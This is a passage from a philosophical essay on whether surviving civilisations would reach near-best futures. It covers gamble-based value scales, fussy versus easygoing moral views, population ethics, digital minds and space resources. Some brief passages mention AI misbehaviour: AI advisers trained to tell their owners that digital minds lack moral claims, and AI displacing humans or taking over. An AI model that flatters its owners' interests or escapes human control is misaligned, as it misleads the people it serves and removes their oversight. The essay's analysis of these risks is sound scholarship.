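# Are good futures a narrow target? How the goods of a future combine, and how much value survival alone secures

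## The question and how the value of a future is measured

Research on humanity's long-run future has concentrated on survival, which means preventing human extinction and takeover by AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones. A separate question is how good the future would be if those efforts succeeded. Some people expect a surviving civilisation that is rich, free and peaceful to come close to the best future it could have had. Others think it might easily miss most of the value it could have achieved, perhaps through one mistake that nobody living in it would notice. William MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) separates two quantities: Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. If Flourishing is already high, preventing catastrophe would secure most of the attainable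 value, but if it is low, much of the possible gain lies in improving the futures in which people survive.

The usual test case is an imagined society that *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) calls common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion people live in it, on Earth or beyond if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and communities. Science and technology keep advancing without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

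Few people would deny that this is a good future. It is harder to say whether it is nearly as good as the future could be, because that requires a way to measure how much better one future is than another.

### Measuring value with gambles

Participants in this debate measure the value of futures by comparing gambles. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their longer essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) define future X as twice as good as future Y if a 50–50 gamble between X and near-term extinction is exactly as good as getting Y for certain. If the gamble is better than getting Y for certain, X is more than twice as good.

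We can turn this into a scale by giving extinction the value 0 and the best future that humanity could realistically reach the value 1. We then compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that yields the best future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The gamble is better when *p* is close to 1 and worse when *p* is close to 0, so the two are equally good at some probability in between. If a person thinks they are equally good at *p* = 0.8, the expected value of the gamble is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so on her view common-sense utopia also has a value of 0.8. Another person may put that probability, and so the value of common-sense utopia, at 0.0001, although both might describe the society in the same admiring words.

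This makes it a strong claim that a pleasant future falls below half of what was possible. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a gamble with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for sure, since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this does not seem obvious, and when a gamble offers only a 10% chance of the best future, their own first reaction is to strongly favour the guaranteed utopia. They also distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing it, since someone can believe that the gamble has the higher value and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on behalf of everyone else.

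The 0 and the 1 are conventional reference points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale, so a future full of suffering can be worth far less than 0. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* pointed out that a violent and painful extinction would be worse than nothing, while one after a million pleasant years would be much better. The reply conceded that the definition of 0 should at least have specified near-term extinction, and that an outcome worth exactly 0 would need a very specific description.

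### Which moral views fit the scale

A moral view can supply such numbers only if its rankings meet certain conditions. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the first result of this kind in 1944, according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the 1944 result, which concerned one person's preferences, to the question of which outcomes are impartially better.

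The ranking of gambles must meet four conditions. Of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good (completeness). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C (transitivity), and some gamble that yields either A or C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, in the same proportion, must not change which is better (independence).

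Many serious moral views violate at least one of these conditions. Someone might hold that a civilisation of contemplatives and a civilisation of explorers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. This view violates completeness, and it may leave no probability at which the gamble and the guarantee tie. A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum thread on expected utility gives an example that violates continuity, in which unbearable suffering is infinitely worse than any lesser harm. On that view, even the tiniest chance of unbearable suffering is worse than a certain headache, so no gamble between perfect comfort and unbearable suffering is exactly as good as the headache. Some people also reject the idea that outcomes can be impartially better or worse, so they have no ranking to convert into numbers.

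Moorhouse and MacAskill set these views aside without calling them unreasonable, and they describe completeness as a very substantive assumption. Their conclusions therefore apply to a large class of moral views, but not to all of them. The class includes more than consequentialism, the doctrine that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. Someone who believes in rights and promises can rank outcomes in the required way and still refuse to violate a right or break a promise to bring about the best one.

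An older doubt is whether numbers taken from gambles measure goodness at all. The economist John Harsanyi used such numbers in an argument for utilitarianism, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had shown no connection between them and wellbeing. The same worry applies here. A cautious person might think common-sense utopia half as good as the best future and still prefer it to a 60% chance of the best future, and her caution would then count as extra value on the scale. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that "wellbeing" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that the gamble-based numbers could fail to capture. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid the objection by defining amounts of value through gambles. Their claim that a future "loses most of its value" is therefore strictly a claim about gambles,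 and a reader who has some other measure in mind may accept it without being troubled by it.

### Best feasible, near-best and mostly-great futures

The top of the scale needs to be more definite than "the best imaginable", so Moorhouse and MacAskill set it at a future better than 99.99% of the ways things might go. The other thresholds are fractions of that future's value.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
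|---|---|---|
| Near-term extinction | The human population soon falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it | 0 |
| Mostly-great future | At least half as good as a best feasible future | 0.5 or more |
| Near-best future, or eutopia | At least nine-tenths as good as a best feasible future | 0.9 or more |
| Best feasible future | At the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go | 1 |

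"Eutopia" comes from the Greek for "good" and, unlike "utopia", does not imply perfection or impossibility.

The percentile depends on whose probabilities are used. Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind an observer who knows far more than anyone does now, but not how chaotic processes will turn out. They also hold the benchmark fixed, because otherwise work that improved every possible future would raise the benchmark too and seem to have achieved nothing. The benchmark does differ between moral views, since a best feasible future for someone who cares only about pleasure may be a poor one for someone who cares about knowledge and friendship.

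A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether the definition leaves out anything important by cutting off the top 0.01%. On an extreme enough view, most of the value might be in that top 0.01%, with a few futures scoring far above 1. The benchmark would then understate how much value a typical future loses.

The thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9 exist so that people can ask how common very good futures are. Crossing one adds no extra value. Raising a future from 0.1 to 0.2 adds the same amount of value as raising it from 0.45 to 0.55, even though the second change moves it into the mostly-great range.

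### Fussy and easygoing views

How common mostly great futures are depends on the moral view used to rank them. On a fussy view, few of the futures that might follow survival are mostly great, while on an easygoing view a wide range of them are. Views can be more or less fussy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, as a rough threshold, that a view is fussy if such a future has less than a 1% chance of being mostly great.

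The total view is an example of a fussy moral theory. It holds that the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so a second happy world adds as much as the first. Common-sense utopia, which Moorhouse and MacAskill assume stays within our solar system, therefore has a tiny value compared with a civilisation that fills many galaxies with equally happy lives. Someone with an easygoing view might reply that the extra galaxies add little once a hundred billion people are flourishing, and that how those people live makes little difference as long as they are free and happy.

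The chance in this definition is conditional rather than a forecast. The condition is that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes as such, whatever those turn out to be. People in these futures still pursue comfort, profit, love, faith and their various causes, but they make no large, deliberate attempt to work out what would be best and steer towards it. The test therefore measures how much of the value would arise as a by-product of people pursuing other things.

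### A narrow target can be hit, and a miss can still be good

The claim that the target is narrow is about ethics and the range of possible futures, while predicting whether humanity will miss it also requires a view about what people will do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for eutopia to a voyage to an uninhabited island. A large island close to port is easy to reach even with careless steering. A ship can also reach a small island if it has good navigation, or if it sends out scouting boats and one of them lands. Similarly, a society might reach a narrow target because most of its members come to agree on what is best, or because some of them do and they bargain successfully with the rest. So a person can consistently hold a very fussy view and be hopeful about the future, if she also expects people to steer well.

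A future can fall far short of the best and still be good. In an online discussion of the series, Moorhouse, in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), warned that expressing value as a fraction of a best feasible future creates a misleading mood. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren but may not be. If common-sense utopia has a value of 0.00001 and today's world, continued for just as long, has a value of 0.000001, both would look like zero on a chart. Yet the first future is ten times as good as the second, and the happiness in it is no less real because something enormously better was possible. MacAskill suggests that the step from the present world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible future.

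Some futures that miss the target would be terrible, including some worse than extinction. Moorhouse explained in the same thread that he and MacAskill said little about such futures to keep their argument focused, not because they thought them negligible or very unlikely.

A participant named Rafael objected to the island comparison. He granted that most plausible moral views are fussy, but preferred to picture society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. If the ship will probably miss the island anyway, he asked, why not concentrate on steering it reliably towards better regions? Moorhouse replied that aiming at great futures is a rule of thumb for raising expected value, and that an act with the highest expected value can still be wrong. He hoped the two aims would recommend similar things in practice, since a concentration of power, for example, looks bad for both.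 Rafael's objection has some force against treating arrival as all that counts, but less against the scale itself, on which every improvement counts according to its size.

### Where the debate comes from

The idea that one defect could ruin an otherwise splendid future is older than the gamble-based scale. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), a writer on the risks of AI, argued that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one could make the future worthless. He was thinking of powerful machines that lacked some part of what humans care about, such as the wish not to do the same thing over and over. In *What We Owe the Future*, which he discussed with 80,000 Hours (2022) on its release that August, MacAskill considered whether the future would be good or bad on balance. He leaned towards good, partly because people usually produce good things on purpose and bad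 things as side effects. The series *Better Futures*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025, shifted attention to how far a good future might fall short of the best. *No Easy Eutopia* is its second essay. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, devoted a week to the series in April 2026. Tremlett (2026) announced the week in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, along with the thread in which Moorhouse answered his readers.

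## The case that futures without catastrophe could still lose most of their value

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by pointing out that since the start of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid hereditary ranks. They blame these arrangements on the moral beliefs of the time, not on a shortage of resources, and add that often even the victims did not find them obviously wrong. If this is right, wealth does not automatically end such wrongs, and a peaceful, prosperous future could contain one as serious as slavery.

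### Past and present moral catastrophes

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society are responsible. He thinks modern Western societies are probably guilty of one without knowing it, because nearly every other society has had large moral blind spots. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams also expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

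He also argues from the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% confident that our abortion laws are not a moral catastrophe, and equally confident about our prisons and thirteen other practices. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. The chance would be higher if the errors tended to occur together, for instance because one false belief caused several of them. It would fall to 25% if no two errors could occur together.

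Factory farming is the main present-day example. Moorhouse and MacAskill count tens of billions of animals living in misery on farms every year, and say this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing from modern growth. They conclude that the world's balance of good and bad may be no better today than it was centuries ago. Williams shows that giving animals even a little weight can lead to a troubling result. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is one hundredth as conscious as a human being, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, an essay by an employee of Forethought, notes that nobody held a moral consultation before starting the first factory farm.

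People who give animals no weight often believe that some other catastrophe is happening. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. People who give foreigners and compatriots equal weight point to the millions of children who die each year of easily preventable diseases. Many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that on each of these views modern society has lost a significant fraction of its potential value. They do not claim that the present world is worse than extinction on these views, or that it has been getting worse.

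This record is weaker evidence about a rich future than about a poor one. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves describe a person with severe chronic pain who is otherwise satisfied with life. Her life is going badly, but a cure might make it nearly ideal, and the world could be in a similar position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says the last century left people richer, freer and more knowledgeable, but wiser decisions could have left them much better off. Factory farming can support either optimism or pessimism. Cheap substitutes for meat might end it without any change in moral beliefs, but it also expanded as people grew richer and bought more meat. The case for pessimism therefore depends on finding errors that wealth and freedom would not correct.

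### Four choices with no safe option

Moorhouse and MacAskill look for such errors in societies like common-sense utopia, where people get most of what they want for themselves. They argue that many questions have no safe option, no choice that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. Williams makes the same point about present policy, where even doing nothing might be terribly wrong. A country can fight too many foreign wars and shed blood without justification, or fight too few and fail people it had a duty to rescue from tyranny.

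A future society will face this difficulty when it decides how many people there should be. Suppose its resources can support either ten billion people at a wellbeing level of 100 or ten trillion people at a level of 5. On the total view, the small population is worth 1 trillion units and the large one 50 trillion, so choosing the small one loses 98% of the value. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only by the amount its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. If the critical level is 10, the small population is worth 0.9 trillion and the large one minus 50 trillion. A compromise of 500 billion people at a level of 20 would be the best of the three on the critical-level view, but it would achieve only a fifth of the maximum on the total view.

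More thought may not resolve the conflict. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to proofs that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a set of seemingly obvious conditions. The length of lives raises a similar problem. A future might contain vast numbers of digital beings that people run for one task and then shut down. Even if they were all happy, their lives might be too short to reach the critical level, which would make the future worse than an empty one.

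A second possible error concerns the moral status of digital minds. If humans own digital minds as they own software today, they may treat these minds much worse than would be ideal. Even contented digital minds might have far poorer lives than they could have had, so value could be lost without any suffering. If death is bad in itself, switching digital minds off or altering them drastically could amount to killing on an enormous scale. Some philosophers also think it wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its work.

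Giving digital minds full rights, including the vote, has its own danger. Their numbers could grow much faster than ours, and they would soon hold most of the votes and largely control how society runs. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasted people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for worthy successors whose values differ radically from ours. Protecting digital minds from harm without letting them vote would reduce both dangers, but anyone who thinks inequality between humans and digital minds is unjust in itself would still object.

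Even a society that cared equally about every mind would need a view of what makes a life go well. Hedonists believe that only the quality of conscious experience matters. Objective-list theorists believe that things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better, whether or not they bring pleasure. Others believe that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Today this dispute makes little practical difference, because money, education and health help people on all three theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and diverge widely everywhere else.

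An advanced civilisation could design minds whose lives have very different value under different theories of wellbeing, and it could be proud of the result even if it had relied on the wrong theory. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no autonomy, growth or friendships. On an objective-list theory, this could lose almost everything of value. Or it might support people who strive, love, discover things and make art. If hedonism is true, it would have wasted resources that could have produced far more bliss in happiness machines.

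The last of the four choices concerns resources beyond the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the first wave of settlement may capture nearly all the resources that will ever be reachable, and that it could start within years or decades if AI causes an industrial explosion. If whoever arrives first is allowed to keep what they find, a tiny number of people, perhaps the most ruthless, could end up in control. If everyone alive gets an equal share and trade is limited, much may go to people who have no use for it, squander it or use it to do harm.

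Leaving space alone is no safer. Some environmentalists, and some people who give suffering overwhelming weight, might think the only good outcome is to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature reserve. Anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would see that as losing most of the possible value. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* doubted that such questions are so difficult, and proposed a universe full of computers running intelligent minds, each in its own fantasy world. The commenter thought it plausible that people would agree on this after careful thought. The proposal would appeal to many hedonists, but anyone who wants the nature reserve would consider it a disaster.

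### Other possible errors

Moorhouse and MacAskill list nine further ways a future could lose much of its value. For example, a society might tolerate some suffering for the sake of autonomy, even though suffering matters far more than its members think. It might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as nearly all countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might create countless copies of one excellent life although variety matters, or allow extreme inequality between enhanced people and ordinary humans although inequality is bad in itself. The first generation with enough power might also make its own values permanent without having examined them.

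Impatience is another item on the list. A society that discounts each year after 2100 by 2% gives the year 2300 less than 2% of the weight of 2100. It would accept a loss in every year from 2300 until a million years from now in return for an improvement twice as large in 2101 (an example adapted from Moorhouse and MacAskill).

The rest of the list is more speculative. People might ignore evidence that they live in a simulation, or mishandle choices that involve infinite value. They might also mishandle acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's behaviour. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that their list is far from complete, since people have only recently thought of some of these problems. They also warn that a society obsessed with avoiding moral error could become meddling and paranoid, and so stifle the freedom and openness it needs to improve.

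### Why the inhabitants might not notice

A society that had made one of these errors might contain no one with a reason to complain. People who never existed cannot protest that the population is too small, and most people today do not find it intuitive that adding happy people makes a society better. Future people could also engineer their own and their children's preferences so that they were delighted with a mediocre world. Owners of digital minds would have an interest in believing that those minds had no moral claims, and they might train their AI advisers to agree.

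Utopia can seem close even if so much can go wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this feeling to the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to improvements in one's life. A person thinks a certain job would make her life almost perfect, but once she has it she notices other things that are missing. Similarly, we may imagine that ending poverty and war would bring the world close to its best, but once we were used to that world, we would see how much better it could still become. This could happen many times. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the comparison is imperfect, because a person on the treadmill knows she wants more, while people in a flawed future may be perfectly content.

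The treadmill could explain why utopia would seem close even if it were far away, but it does not show that utopia is far away. Getting used to things can also make people underrate them. People who have lived for years in a wonderful society may take its benefits for granted, in which case their earlier, more enthusiastic estimate of it was more accurate.

### What disagreement can show

The examples show that reasonable moral views conflict over what a good future would contain, but not that the correct view is fussy. Suppose there are ten reasonable views and ten equally likely kinds of future, and on each view a different kind is mostly great. Every future is a failure on nine of the ten views. Yet on each view a tenth of the futures are mostly great, which is ten times the 1% that Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest as a threshold for fussiness.

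A view is fussy only if it is itself demanding, for instance because it makes the future's value depend on several questions at once. If there are seven independent questions, each with two equally likely answers, and a single wrong answer removes more than half of the value, only one future in 128 (just under 1%) is mostly great. But few people hold a view on which every question in Moorhouse and MacAskill's list matters. A hedonist cares whether digital minds are happy, but not about ownership or variety for their own sake. A list of everything that matters on *some* reasonable view is bound to be longer than the list for any single view.

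Disagreement still gives an uncertain person a reason to keep her hopes modest. If she considers the ten views equally likely to be correct, whichever future arrives has only a 10% chance of being mostly great. More reflection might reduce this pessimism, because it comes from not knowing which view is correct, but reflection would not widen a target that really is narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they do not mean to assume the right answers, and they admit that their examples leave room for views on which a mostly great future is easy to reach. For example, someone who believes that freedom and abundance are nearly all that matters could accept that many people would dislike common-sense utopia and still think those people are mistaken.

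Williams explicitly assumes that there are moral truths about which a whole society can be wrong. A commenter on a blog post that endorses his argument, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, replied that there is "no one true reference frame". On this view, people in a hundred years may condemn us, but only by their own standards. If that is right, the past societies we condemn were not mistaken, and Williams's induction fails. But someone who rejects moral truth can still worry about how much of what she cares about is likely to come about.

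### Grave wrongs and lost value

Moorhouse and MacAskill adopted Williams's term "moral catastrophe" but changed its meaning. Williams had wrongdoing in mind, while they use the term for a sufficiently large loss of value, however few people are responsible. A society can therefore be guilty of a moral catastrophe in Williams's sense and still be mostly great. His examples involve about a million victims a year, which is one person in 8,000 in a world of eight billion. If everyone else is happy and we add up wellbeing, the victims' mistreatment halves the value of that world only if each of them loses as much wellbeing as 4,000 happy people have. Moorhouse and MacAskill get larger losses by multiplying the goods of a future instead of adding them, so that a very low score on one good greatly reduces the value of the whole.

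Considering gambles gives another reason for the same caution. Someone who thinks abortion is murder may believe that the present world contains an immense evil, yet she may not hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of an otherwise similar world without abortion and a 40% chance of extinction. If she thinks the gamble is no better than the present world, then however strongly she condemns the present world, she values it at least 60% as much as the better one.

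Factory farming passes the test more easily, because the animals outnumber us. If their suffering cancels out more than half of the good in human lives, the world has lost more than half of its value even if we simply add up the good and the bad, although people disagree sharply about how much that suffering counts. The four choices about the future are also better candidates than most historical wrongs, because a mistaken theory of wellbeing or population policy could affect nearly every life in a civilisation and nearly everything it did with its resources, whereas slave-owners wronged part of the population.

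The word "catastrophe" is also misleading in another way. Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* charges that longtermists would consider it a catastrophe if Earth became even a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise for hundreds of millions of years. On some fussy views, such a paradise would achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that was possible. But Moorhouse's April 2026 caution about low fractions applies here too, since it could still be far better than the present world.

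## The case that most reasonable futures would be very good

Many people would suspect that a moral view is wrong if it counts a peaceful, happy world as a failure. MacAskill and Moorhouse feel this too. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, they at first much prefer the certainty of common-sense utopia to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction a few hundred years from now. They go on to argue that their intuition about this gamble is mistaken.

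### What refusing the gamble implies

They cite no survey, but it is hard to believe many people would want the gamble. Fear for ourselves or our children cannot be the main reason to refuse, because the extinction would come long after everyone alive today had died. The reason seems to be that common-sense utopia already has so much of what people hope for that they wouldn't give it up for a one-in-ten chance of something better.

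But the gamble is worth about 0.1 on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, so refusing it implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than that. Someone who values common-sense utopia at 0.2 would also refuse, while believing that it loses four-fifths of the attainable value. To count it as mostly great, she would have to refuse every gamble that offered less than an even chance of the best future. Many people probably would, but refusing the 10% gamble doesn't show this. That refusal does conflict with the total view, on which, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, even a 0.001% chance of the best future is far better than a utopia that never leaves the solar system.

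There are also reasons to distrust the intuition. Moorhouse and MacAskill think our judgements about the value of the whole future are especially prone to bias, because neither experience nor theory constrains them much. Common-sense utopia is also easier to picture, because its description includes happy people, many cultures and a restored natural world, while "a truly best-case future" comes with no details. Someone who imagines the best case as a slightly nicer version of common-sense utopia will naturally refuse to risk extinction for it.

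Our intuitions are also hard to interpret when futures differ in size. If the best future contained a thousand times as many happy people as we first imagined, or even a million times as many, most people's preference would probably hardly change. A defender of the total view can say that we are unable to picture the difference between such numbers. Someone with an easygoing view can say that we picture it well enough, and that the extra people really do add little. Both explanations predict the same reaction, so we cannot use it to decide between them. This weakens the intuition as evidence for easygoing views, but it does not support fussy ones.

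### Easygoing liberalism

The intuition is more persuasive if an account of what matters supports it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one, which they call easygoing liberalism, before arguing against it. An easygoing liberal wants people to be able to live the lives they choose and is not "too fussed about exactly what they choose". On this view, material abundance and individual freedom are roughly enough for a mostly-great future.

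This view is appealing largely because it accommodates disagreement. If a society must settle on the correct theory of wellbeing, a mistake can spoil nearly every life in it, whereas if each person acts on her own theory, a mistake mostly affects the person who made it. Contemplatives and explorers can live side by side, and societies could differ enormously in their religions, arts and ways of life and still be mostly great. This is a claim about value, so if it is correct, the target is wide.

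But freedom benefits only those who exist and can choose. Common-sense utopia also has very little suffering among animals and non-biological beings, which human freedom does not guarantee. A liberal who cares about these beings needs some further reason to expect free, rich people to treat them well. She also has to decide what to think of people designed to want very little, who might get everything they want and still have poor lives. She could require that people form their preferences freely, but every such condition narrows the target.

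Easygoing liberalism also implies that no future could be far better than a free, rich society. Someone can agree that freedom and abundance would make the future very good and still believe that many more people, or much better lives, would make it far better. To call the free, rich society mostly great, she must in effect believe that value has a ceiling, or at least that it rises very slowly once people have enough.

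### Laziness and cruelty

In *An argument for why the future may be good*, West (2017) gives a reason to expect better treatment of those who cannot choose. He had once expected a bad future because of factory farming. American farmers raised and killed about ten billion land animals a year, about thirty per person in the country, and technology had made the animals' lives worse. Farmers once had to let chickens outside to prevent vitamin D deficiency. Synthetic vitamins removed that need, and antibiotics let farmers pack the birds so tightly that each has about two-thirds of a sheet of paper to stand on.

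An acquaintance changed West's mind by suggesting that people are lazy and seldom evil. They accept suffering when it saves them effort, so the outcome depends on whether the easiest way to get what they want involves suffering. Cars and lorries ended the beating of horses and mules without people becoming kinder, and cheap meat substitutes might do the same for chickens. People will also make small sacrifices to avoid cruelty. Some become vegans or pay extra for chocolate made without slave labour, and West knows of no large group that goes out of its way to cause more cruelty. More people should therefore choose to avoid cruelty as doing so takes less sacrifice.

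The argument that laziness will eliminate suffering depends on efficient methods being free of suffering. They might not be, especially if consciousness has many uses. Somebody who wants to act out a historical adventure might find it easiest to simulate a whole world of conscious characters, some of whom suffer. Owners of digital minds might find punishment an efficient way to motivate them. With enough computing power, a small minority who did such things could cause immense suffering.

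The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* is much more pessimistic. It suggests that subroutines in advanced AI systems may resemble the pain programs in our brains closely enough to suffer, and that the pursuit of profit and power may outweigh compassion. It estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate excludes happiness and any compromise between groups with different values, so it is compatible with a future that is good on balance.

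Even if West is right about suffering, a world with little of it might contain few people or none, or many people with shallow lives. His argument gives some reason to expect the default future to be good, but no reason to expect it to be close to the best.

### Patience and competition

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, considers two ways a good future might come about. Self-interested people might bargain and create a world that is good to live in, or altruists might use their influence to create one on purpose. Christiano is more hopeful about the altruists, because he expects people who care about the distant future to end up with most of the influence over it.

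*Why might the future be good?* argues that anyone with a long-term goal has a reason to survive and gather resources to spend on it later. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people should therefore compete for resources as hard as a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. This contradicts the common belief that natural selection rewards selfishness.

Evolution has not favoured patience so far, because animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from distant goals and cannot reliably pass on their values. Children form values of their own, and new employees gradually shift a charity's views back towards those of the people it can hire. If machine intelligence let each generation control the values of the next, both obstacles would weaken. Selection would then favour patience, much as patient investors eventually accumulate most of the wealth.

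Christiano thinks that, setting aside what people want for themselves in the near term, their hopes for the distant future are mostly generous, sensitive to fairness and open to revision. If they bargain successfully, he expects the result to be "only modestly" worse than his own ideal, perhaps by a factor of 10 and probably not by a factor of 1,000. But if his ideal is close to the best feasible future, a factor of 10 would mean losing about 90% of the attainable value. The resulting future would be worth about 0.1, well short of mostly great.

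Christiano is optimistic because he expects people to aim deliberately for a good future. He does not expect most of the value to arise as a by-product of self-interest, which gives people little reason to create large populations or to make sure that their successors can feel joy. On his values, a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, which is close to what Moorhouse and MacAskill mean by a fussy view. He thinks altruists with a hundredth of the resources would still create most of the value.

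Patience also helps people whose goals are terrible. Suppose altruists start as 1% of the population and double every generation, while fanatics start as 0.1% and triple. If everyone else's numbers stay constant, the altruists' share peaks at about 29% after seven generations and falls to 15% after ten, when the fanatics make up 84%. No group would keep up such growth for long, but the example shows that altruists can outgrow the indifferent majority and still lose to the fanatics. In reply to a commenter, Christiano acknowledged that people's values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that humanity would handle this above 50% but below 90%.

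Altruists could also spread almost as fast as people who care only about expansion, so they need not lose a race for resources. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations begin to settle the universe at the same time, one to create happy lives and the other simply to spread as fast as it can. The first can nearly keep up by sending out self-replicating probes and waiting until the most distant reachable galaxies have been settled before it turns resources into good lives. The instruction to create those lives later takes up almost no room in a probe. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends before such a small gap could matter, as it eventually would in an endless race.

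This removes one reason for pessimism, but it doesn't make good futures a wider target. If the two civilisations divided the reachable galaxies equally and the expansionists created nothing of value, the result would be half as good, on the total view, as if the other civilisation had settled everything. Even that requires a civilisation that wants to create happy lives and keeps that goal for billions of years. Machines can protect instructions from random change far better than genes can, but someone has to give them good instructions first.

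### How much a small mistake costs

A patient, well-meaning civilisation could still have slightly mistaken values. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* implies that this could be ruinous, because he thinks a worthwhile future must inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagines one civilisation that never tires of repetition and another that flourishes outwardly but has no consciousness. Both examples involve a particular kind of small difference, one that removes something important altogether. Even if both futures would be worthless, it does not follow that every slight error in values would be as bad.

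Fussy and easygoing people can agree about the size of a mistake but disagree about how sensitive value is to it. In a simple model, the best future has a value of 1, and missing it by a distance *x* along some dimension reduces that value by *kx*², where *k* measures this sensitivity. If *x* = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 when *k* = 1, but 1 when *k* = 100, which is all of the value. A society that made slightly too little music might lose only the 0.01, while one with a slightly wrong test for consciousness might lose everything.

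If any small difference in values made a future nearly worthless, each of us should expect almost nothing from a future run by other people, because no two people have exactly the same values. Some people may accept this conclusion. Christiano's factor of 10 is a middle position: by his lights, a future guided by other people's values would lose most of the possible value but still be very good.

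Mistakes also do less harm if people can undo them, so it matters a lot whether a society corrects its errors before they become permanent. This is a reason for optimism about errors that cause complaints, but less so about the errors that most worry Moorhouse and MacAskill, because everyone in a common-sense utopia might be content despite them.

### The record of progress

Optimists can also point out that people have become richer and more capable for two centuries. Elias Schmied argues in *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon* (2026) that this is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. He describes history as a competition between increasingly sophisticated agents, in which growth benefits the dominant kind for a while but also produces the agents that eventually replace it. Chickens gained food and greater numbers from the early growth of the human economy, but the same growth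 later put them into factory farms. It would have been very strange for AI to appear in the stagnant Europe of the thirteenth century, because a society that can build something that might displace it will already have gained a lot from the growth that made this possible.

Prosperity would therefore be likely whether or not the long-run future was going to be good for humans. Suppose the probability of prosperity is 90% if the future will be good and 80% if machines will displace us. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees prosperity should raise her probability of a good future only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

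Schmied wants people to partly discount the record, but to count any progress beyond what his theory predicts as evidence. The abolition of legal slavery might qualify, since societies could perhaps have grown rich without abolishing it. But he also suggests that democracy may owe a lot to the bargaining power people gained by being economically useful, which they could lose. His argument bears most directly on whether humans will keep control. Considering only futures without an AI takeover excludes much of what worries him, though people could also lose influence gradually without anyone seizing it.

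### Moorhouse's coherent optimists

In April 2026 a reader suggested that we should expect the future to be neutral in value, because future people may be very different from us. Moorhouse replied in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* with four coherent ways to remain hopeful. He thinks these may be harder to defend than they first appear, but are "not totally doomed".

Someone might want whatever is ultimately valuable, without knowing what that is, and trust future societies to converge on it. Someone else might want whatever she would value after ideal reflection, and expect the future to imitate that reflection closely enough. Both can believe that good futures are a tiny target, because their optimism depends on moral convergence rather than on how many futures are good.

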